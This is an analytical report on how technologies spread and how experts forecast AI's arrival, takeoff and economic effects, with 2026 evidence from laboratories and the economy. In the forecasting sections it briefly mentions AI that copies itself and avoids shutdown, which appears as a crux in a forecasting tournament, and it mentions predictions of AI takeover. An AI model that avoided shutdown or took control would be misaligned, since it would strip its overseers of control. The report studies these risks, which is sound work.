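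Premodern societies were separate for even longer. Matthijs Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, argues that they should count as evidence about AI. He has collected cases of unusual technological paths, such as Cahokia, a large, hierarchical Native American society without writing. He considers five ways to support the common objection that these were not truly technological civilisations, and rejects them all.

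If we identify civilisations by familiar features such as stone monuments and roads, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converged on those technologies. Looking for lasting works of art leaves out people who built in wood. The Kushan empire put up a wooden tower at least 400 feet high near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned it down. Judging societies by how well they treated their people would exclude the inventions of oppressive states, and judging them by their resilience would favour those that happened to survive.

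The fifth criterion is whether a society contributed to the Industrial Revolution. Maas thinks most people have this criterion in mind, but points out that historians still disagree about what caused the Revolution. Few earlier inventions mattered if the cause was cheap coal, while different societies had a chance to contribute if it was printing or a culture of improvement.

Robert Heilbroner gave a more serious reason for setting these cases aside. In a later essay on determinism, he wrote that an "economic force field" guides technical change under capitalism, so we can say far more about its path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient Rome. Maas answers that premodern economies also changed, and that their slower pace of change makes it easier to isolate the effects of a single technology.

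Both answers are reasonable but don't fully meet the objection. Cahokia's lack of writing, like the Aztecs' lack of carts, counts against a fixed order of inventions but not against the claim about competition, because Cahokia had no literate neighbours to compete with. Maas's collection also has the same fault as Ogburn and Thomas's list, because he collects surprising differences without counting the times when societies did the same thing. He accepts that both kinds of case need weighing.

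The Cold War is more useful here because the two sides were both isolated and competing. Soviet and American mathematics grew apart for decades, but the Soviet computer industry eventually copied IBM. Competition may therefore narrow what states build more than what their researchers study. Clancy reaches a similar position by a different argument in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. He expects policy to strongly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but thinks the major ones would eventually be invented anyway.

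### How long technologies take to arrive

Once somebody has invented a technology, other countries take widely varying times to adopt it. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured the delay for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They had no reliable record of first use in most places, so they inferred it from the shape of each country's growth curve. In simplified form, after an adjustment for income, the curve is

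log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D)

Here t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. It grows by 0.69 × c between the fifth and tenth years, but by only about 0.1 × c between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have started recently. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in about 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

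The average adoption lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010, and the median was 35. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet.

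Comin and Hobijn discarded 394 of their 1,278 estimates because the curve implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. Some of these countries had been through civil war or decolonisation, and others had no records from the early years. The remaining sample may therefore leave out places where adoption was unusually difficult.

Part of the apparent shortening of adoption lags is due to the data ending in 2003. The data can't show a lag of more than twenty years for a technology invented in 1983, and they leave out countries that hadn't adopted it by 2003. But the cutoff can't explain the whole change. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than fifteen years.

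The measured lag depends heavily on the starting date chosen for each technology. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), economists at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They date mobile phones from 1973 and get a lag of 14 years. They date 2G, the first digital mobile networks in their data, from a commercial launch in 1991 and get 8 years. Solar power has a lag of 56 years because they start from a laboratory device of 1954. An economist measuring the spread of AI could start from the neural networks of the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT, and the two lags would differ by more than sixty years.

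### How much countries use what they have

A country can adopt a technology early but use little of it. In the equation, a late start shifts the curve to the right, while light use reduces *a*, which lowers the curve. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated adoption lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies. The lags of poor countries have moved closer to those of rich ones over two centuries, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones.

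Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in diffusion reproduced about three quarters of this increase. Late arrival of technologies mattered more in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use mattered more in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't explain why intensity of use diverged. Their measure of intensity also includes anything specific to a country and a technology that the rest of the model leaves out, such as bad roads or a tax on imported lorries.

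Fink and colleagues found a similar gap for most technologies, as this selection from their estimates shows.

| Technology | Starting date | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use, compared with advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
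| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

They take the last row as a sign that digital technology lets poorer countries catch up with richer ones or even overtake them. The evidence for this is thin. The only post-1990 technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network, and for these they measured how many people live within reach of a signal, not how many use it or for what. The internet and personal computers, which are also digital, show the old gap. In the new data, advanced economies also seem to be pulling ahead again in how soon they adopt technologies, but that result rests on 12 observations.

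In an earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by an average of 4% a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with the finding that intensity of use diverged, because latecomers to a technology such as the telephone slowly catch up with early adopters, but the gap that remains once the timing has evened out is larger for newer technologies than for older ones. Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to another. That gives some support to Jeffrey Ding's emphasis on skills, since engineers and schools help a country with many technologies, although wealth and stable government would produce the same pattern.

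### Whether innovations come in waves

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff described waves of about fifty years in prices and output. Joseph Schumpeter later attributed them to innovation, and in 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that radical innovations cluster during depressions. He thought firms neglect risky ideas when business is good because their old products are still profitable.

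Innovations that arrive at random can still appear to cluster. If major innovations arrive at random at an average of one a year, about 37% of years will have none and about 8% will have three or more, so any long list will contain empty stretches and busy ones. In this kind of random process, called a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. If the variance is larger, which is called overdispersion, something more than simple chance is producing the clusters.

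Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reviews the attempts to test this and finds fault with most of them. Mensch took many of his dates from a book of case studies that wasn't meant to be a representative sample. Alfred Kleinknecht and Solomos Solomou used tests designed for bell-shaped data, but yearly counts of rare events don't follow a bell curve. They also divided history into periods based on an earlier dating of the waves, which can make random highs and lows look significant.

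Silverberg and Bart Verspagen combined the existing lists of basic innovations, counted each innovation once and used its earliest date. In *Breaking the Waves* they fitted a Poisson model that allowed the average rate to change over time. A model that also allowed overdispersion fitted better, so innovations cluster. But the clusters didn't come at regular intervals, and a busy period didn't make the next one busier. They concluded that those who attribute long economic waves to clusters of innovations "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

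Other studies do find waves or cycles in innovation. Kleinknecht, in *Are There Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, accepts that the evidence for waves before the mid-nineteenth century is very poor, but finds two later waves, each 10 to 15 years ahead of a wave in the economy. Two waves are too few to establish a cycle. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a Poisson model with repeating cycles to basic innovations from 1764 to 1976 and found five cycles, lasting 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The longest could repeat only three and a half times in that period, and a model with five cycles can fit many irregular series.

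Patents offer far more data, but the results conflict. *Knowledge-generating Efficiency in Innovation Systems* (2015) compared American patents from 1840 to 2013 with Kondratieff's waves and found no match. *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (2024) found a 56-year cycle using Mensch's list up to 1960 and worldwide patents after that. By its own account, personal bias may have affected the list, and the change of measure in 1960 makes the later part of the cycle hard to trust. Patents may be the wrong evidence in any case, because most protect small improvements, which arrive much more smoothly than radical inventions.

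Economic growth data can't easily settle whether long waves exist either. Detecting a fifty-year cycle requires at least one or two centuries of annual figures, and economists must first remove the long upward trend. Silverberg warns that, without a good reason to prefer one kind of trend, removing it can create almost any long cycle the researcher wants.

### What is left of Perez's theory

Carlota Perez, who works in Schumpeter's tradition, presents her theory in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009) as part of an effort to find regularities in innovation. But the theory depends more on whether innovations are related than on how many there are. If twenty major innovations arrived evenly over twenty years and fifteen of them concerned electricity, Silverberg and Verspagen's test would find no cluster, but Perez could still see a revolution. Their result therefore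 doesn't refute her account of boom, crash and golden age.

It does remove one possible reason for expecting the sequence to repeat at regular intervals. The gaps between the starts of her revolutions range from 33 to 63 years, and four intervals would be a weak basis for predicting the next one even if they were equal. Silverberg reports somewhat better evidence of regularity from infrastructure. Researchers who fitted growth curves to successive transport and energy systems found that they followed one another about fifty years apart, while other technologies were much less regular. Nobody has explained the interval, and there have been few such systems.

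Long waves might arise without clusters of innovations. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert built a model in which innovations arrive at random and investors put more money into whichever technologies earn more. It produced strong fluctuations lasting 40 to 60 years, with no fixed period. This gives some support to a theory based on investment, but the model doesn't include speculative bubbles or reforming governments, so it provides no evidence for the part of Perez's theory that matters most to policymakers.

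Her allies also object to testing long waves on national totals. An essay on BBVA OpenMind argues that new industries boom while old ones shrink, so the total may hardly move even when the economy is changing profoundly. This objection is fair, but it also means that a supporter of the theory should name the industries in advance, because some industries grow fast and others decline in almost any decade.

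### Limits on AI scenarios

The research on duplicate discoveries makes it implausible that closing one laboratory would delay an obviously valuable AI capability by decades, as long as others had the computers to pursue it. An unfashionable idea for making AI safe is more easily delayed. If only one team is looking for it, with a 3% chance of success each year, the team has a 46% chance of finding it within twenty years. The chance that at least one of four independent teams with the same annual odds finds it is 91%. A scenario in which safety methods arrive as reliably as new capabilities therefore has to specify who is looking for them.

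The two periods of isolation suggest that if the United States and China stopped sharing research for twenty years, their scientists would quickly diverge in topics and methods. The two countries could still end up with similar weapons and commercial systems, so a scenario in which their AI remains different needs a reason why neither copies what works for the other. The premodern cases can't provide that reason, but they do rule out the assumption that every advanced society must arrive at the same machines.

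Adoption lags have shortened, so poorer countries are unlikely to wait forty years for AI that runs on phones and networks they already have, as they did for steam and electricity. Personal computers and the internet also arrived quickly, but their use in poorer countries remained about half as intensive as in advanced economies. This is evidence against expecting AI to bring equal benefits everywhere just because everyone can open the same chatbot. AI could be different if it replaces the skilled workers whose absence held back earlier technologies. In that case, ten years after a given AI system becomes available, the gap in use, adjusted for income, should be much smaller than it was for computers.

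These averages don't limit how strong research feedback could be, because people did most of the work of improving all 31 technologies. The averages also can't be used to predict when an AI boom will end. Forecasting a crash or a golden age by adding fifty years to 1971, when the first microprocessor appeared, assumes a cycle that the best tests haven't found. A forecast would have to be based on conditions at the time, such as how much AI companies owe and whether their customers pay enough to cover those debts.

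## Surveys and forecasts: what separates the experts

Past statistics come from technologies that people improved, so they can't show how AI will develop if it takes over its own research. Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Some of the disagreement comes from different theories of technological change, but a good deal of it comes from the wording of the questions, so comparing forecasts isn't a simple way to compare the theories.

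### A 69-year gap in one survey

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The median answer was 2047, but for "full automation of labour" it was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment as well as capability. If so, the surveyed researchers expected organisations to need about seventy years to make full use of machines that already outperformed people, which is an extreme version of the diffusion theory.

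But Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The difference was that one question concerned tasks and the other concerned occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. Perhaps respondents pictured a surgeon or a head teacher and felt, as Narayanan suspects about radiologists, that a job is more than the sum of its tasks. Or they may not have thought it through. Either way, the gap between the dates is poor evidence of how slowly they expected AI to spread.

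The answers were also unstable. A similar survey in 2022 had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, so the dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. All these answers are now out of date, since respondents gave them before AI agents could finish work that takes a person several hours.

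### RAND's three disputes

Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their review, then checked and revised the text themselves. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They trace disagreements about AGI's arrival and effects to three disputes.

| Dispute | Main positions | What would help to settle it |
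|---|---|---|
| Capability: can larger versions of today's systems reach AGI? | Yes, with small improvements; or no, because AI needs new methods | Whether much larger models can handle unfamiliar problems and long tasks |
| Diffusion: how fast would AGI change the economy? | Quickly, because capable AI could remove obstacles to its own use; or slowly, because of law, liability and reorganisation | Possibly nothing until far more capable systems exist |
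| Takeoff: how fast does AI improve after it matches people? | Continuously, with time to respond; suddenly, inside laboratories; or slowly, because of persistent bottlenecks | How much AI research AI does, and whether progress speeds up as a result |

The diffusion and takeoff disputes correspond to theories in this report. The capability dispute is mostly technical, and someone who thinks language models will stall may have no view on how societies adopt inventions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

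Experts even define "takeoff" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence within a month and kept it secret, the takeoff would be complete by Bostrom's definition before the economic growth that Christiano measures had sped up.

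None of the three disputes is about who controls AI or whether countries converge on the same kind of AI, and investment cycles hardly appear. Sarma and colleagues say Carlota Perez's work would become more relevant if AI stagnated. Her theory applies more widely than that, because a crash can ruin investors while the technology continues to improve, as happened after the dot-com crash of 2000.

The review treats investment as an indirect forecast. Large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests they expect a great deal from it. But the review acknowledges that a company may also spend because it can't risk a competitor reaching AGI first. The competition theory predicts heavy spending even by directors who think AGI unlikely, so the spending doesn't show what they believe.

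### Transformationalists and sceptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the deepest disagreements are philosophical. They divide commentators into "transformationalists", who think AI could soon reach AGI and profoundly change society, and sceptics, a more varied group who doubt this. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. They say the camps differ on three questions that no computer scientist can settle: whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead people should try to predict, and how technology develops over the long run.

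The question about technology's path comes closest to a theory of change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that each technology eventually levels off but its successor rises more steeply, so progress as a whole is exponential. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave three reasons to expect machines to surpass humanity: accelerating progress, machines that improve themselves, and people's desire for an advantage over rivals. *AI 2027* also combines research feedback with competition.

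Fisher and Severini also point to a precedent from the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Their evidence is published arguments, which show how people defend a forecast but not necessarily what led them to it. They also draw too sharp a line between philosophy and technical fact. A laboratory can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, and in November 2026 an estimate of this effect changed several prominent forecasts.

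### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If experts disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring them closer. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

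For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its views much.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
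| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century, but their estimates of when it would take charge differed by about four hundred years. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. These are beliefs about how change happens, so theory in a loose sense does separate the groups, though neither belief is as specific as Perez's account of investment or Ding's account of skills. The concerned participants were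 also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Their position may explain this, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen.

The institute asked both groups for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator of AI systems would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the result would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the groups by only 1.2 points. AI's near-term economic effect was a weak crux, so a few years of the productivity statistics that diffusion theorists watch would not have settled this argument. Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that some of the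 disagreement is social.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't represent experts in general. The sceptics' forecasting records haven't shown which side to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall on 38 questions answered in 2022. That tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about AI alone over 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The assumption that the world changes slowly has therefore done badly at predicting AI's capabilities,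 but this doesn't show that it is wrong about extinction or the economy.

The institute now also questions a standing panel of experts. Sarma and colleagues report that in the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that answer, since they compare AI to electricity. The panel was more divided over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous problem in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. This disagreement was about capability, and experts on either side could expect hospitals and courts to adopt AI quickly or slowly.

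### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates and felt somewhat more confident in them because their modelling had improved (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

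Then METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect that, if nobody substantially slows development on purpose, 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

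These forecasts rely on research feedback, though the first relies on it less. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still reached a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating laboratory staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, which includes the feedback, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Feedback matters more for the later step, in which AI goes from automating AI research to automating every office job within months.

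Most of this revision rests on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate also does not settle the main theoretical question, because AI's help would speed up progress for a while whether λ is larger or smaller than β in the earlier research equation.

The main critic, Ege Erdil, also disagrees on this point. Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay and now works at Google DeepMind, spoke with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). His median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself enough to make about ten years of progress in six months, without more computers or much new data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not. Erdil called this probably their biggest disagreement and considers the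 evidence too weak for high confidence.

Both men therefore use the same theory and disagree about the value of one quantity in it. Erdil's position is close to the "persistent bottleneck" view of takeoff in the RAND review. His later date doesn't come from a belief that firms will be slow to adopt AI. In an essay he co-wrote in 2025, he argued that competition makes full automation inevitable.

Others also revised their views after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Christiano's new prediction of very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano was the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, but his new prediction need not mean he has changed his theory, because a gradual process can start soon. Since many of these revisions responded to the same report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number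 of independent forecasts would be.

### Why a date doesn't reveal a theory

Suppose two experts both predict that AI will do most paid work by 2050. One expects AI to be capable of it by 2030 and organisations to need twenty years to adapt. The other expects researchers to need until 2048 to build such AI and firms to adopt it within two years. They would give the same date in a survey, although they hold opposite theories and would give a government opposite advice about 2035. Erdil and Kokotajlo, by contrast, give dates more than a decade apart but hold largely the same theory.

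A survey could separate such people by asking about one step at a time. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the outlook of those who expect superintelligence soon into three claims: that AI will automate and greatly speed up AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Researchers could turn each claim into a conditional question. If AI took over all AI research in January 2028, how much more efficient would it become on the same computers by the end of 2029? If it then surpassed the best doctors, what share of hospitals would let it prescribe drugs unattended five years later? Someone who answered "a thousand times" and "almost none" would believe in both research feedback and slow diffusion, and researchers could not learn this from a forecast of a single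 date.

Better survey questions would still measure only beliefs. A large majority of AI researchers could share a mistaken theory because they trained in the same places and read the same forecasts. They know a great deal about training models, but a hospital manager or an insurer may know better how long it takes to change who is allowed to sign a prescription.

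## Deployed AI in 2025 and 2026: which predictions held

By December 2026, companies were using AI agents for long tasks, so people could judge the theories against deployed AI as well as history and expert opinion. People on several sides of the argument had made predictions earlier, but most were vague, so supporters of three or four theories can claim some of the same events as support.

### Research inside the laboratories

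Research feedback can't begin until AI does a substantial part of AI research, which it was doing by late 2026. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the mix of tasks had changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing work that suits an agent.

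The results were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents also failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, and that agents did very little of the high-level planning. Researchers were each running more experiments than ever before, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025.

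Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

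Amdahl's law gives a rough check on whether AI could be responsible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues credited to AI, the other 74% of the work would have to take about a fifth less time, which is believable, since people also use AI in work that they lead themselves. Outsiders can't check much more than this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

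Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this pace several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) The early part of that scenario's account of research has therefore held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which now looks mistaken.

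### Whether progress keeps speeding up

AI's help makes research faster for a while even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. The newest evidence on whether this speedup will last concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next fragment of text is as uncertain as picking from ten equally likely options, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code.

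*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these scores. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

Research feedback could produce a bend like this, but so could more ordinary causes. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits that explanation. The same article reports a concern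 that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Its author doubts this, although OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), has a similar objection to METR's findings about Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was just getting the benefit of the same training method later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first half of this, dating a 90% acceleration across the industry to April 2024, when agents could do little research. Whatever caused that acceleration, it wasn't AI researchers.

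Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) confirms that pretraining scores leave out this stage.

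In 2026 the mismatch reversed, and perplexity broke its trend while two broad capability indexes did not. As a hypothesis to explain this, METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

All these explanations fit the data up to December 2026, but they imply different outcomes for 2027 and 2028. If OpenAI was catching up on neglected work, the decline in perplexity should slow once the backlog runs out. If Anthropic's faster progress came from a better training method, it should continue at a steady rate. Only strong research feedback implies that progress will keep accelerating without a matching increase in computing power.

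### Slow change in the wider economy

Faster research in the laboratories has hardly shown up in the economic statistics. American output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). From 1996 to 2001, during the computer boom, it grew 2.4% a year.

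Total output grew quickly, at an annual rate of 4.3%, and Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of this growth to investment in AI. So far, AI companies seem to have affected the economy more by buying chips, buildings and electricity than through the work their systems do for customers.

Surveys of workers help to explain why. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025. But people used it during only 5.7% of working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier, and it saved an estimated 1.6% of all working hours. Spread over the period since ChatGPT's release, that saving would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or less if workers took some of the saved time as breaks.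 An effect of that size is easy to miss because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year. Companies adopted AI more slowly than individuals, and only about one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau in autumn 2025 that they used it to produce goods or services. AI agents have improved a great deal since these surveys, so current use is probably higher.

Scientists use AI much more heavily, and their experience suggests what may happen elsewhere. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. Those with growing backlogs were producing hypotheses faster than they could test them, which is the kind of bottleneck that diffusion theorists expect.

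When asked in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". That prediction has been right about productivity so far. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan accepted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but said he wasn't very worried about self-improvement.

AI as Normal Technology said that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of its thesis. The laboratory figures therefore can't refute that thesis, however impressive they become, and critics need evidence from workplaces.

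The *AI 2027* camp has roughly the opposite record. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" eerily accurate, but they think its predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the point about society.

The slow growth counts against the prediction that rapid laboratory progress would spread through the economy within months. The evidence so far does not count against the strong version of research feedback, in which AI overcomes the obstacles to its own adoption, because that version applies only once AI can do all AI research, which it could not in 2026.

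### Jobs

The evidence on employment is harder to assign to a theory. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. The gap came from people firms never hired, and the report lists AI only as a possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

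Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but saw no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Job prospects for young Canadians had also worsened in occupations with little exposure to AI.

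Diffusion theorists can interpret weak hiring as slow adaptation, with firms not replacing people who leave. Competition theorists can interpret it as firms cutting costs wherever a rival might, and believers in research feedback can see it as the start of much faster change. There is also a case that high interest rates explain most of it. Comparing similar firms in the same trade, some using AI agents heavily and some hardly at all, would be more useful than another national total.

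### A fall in share prices

Investors became nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The index was slightly lower on 4 December. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that the PHLX index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

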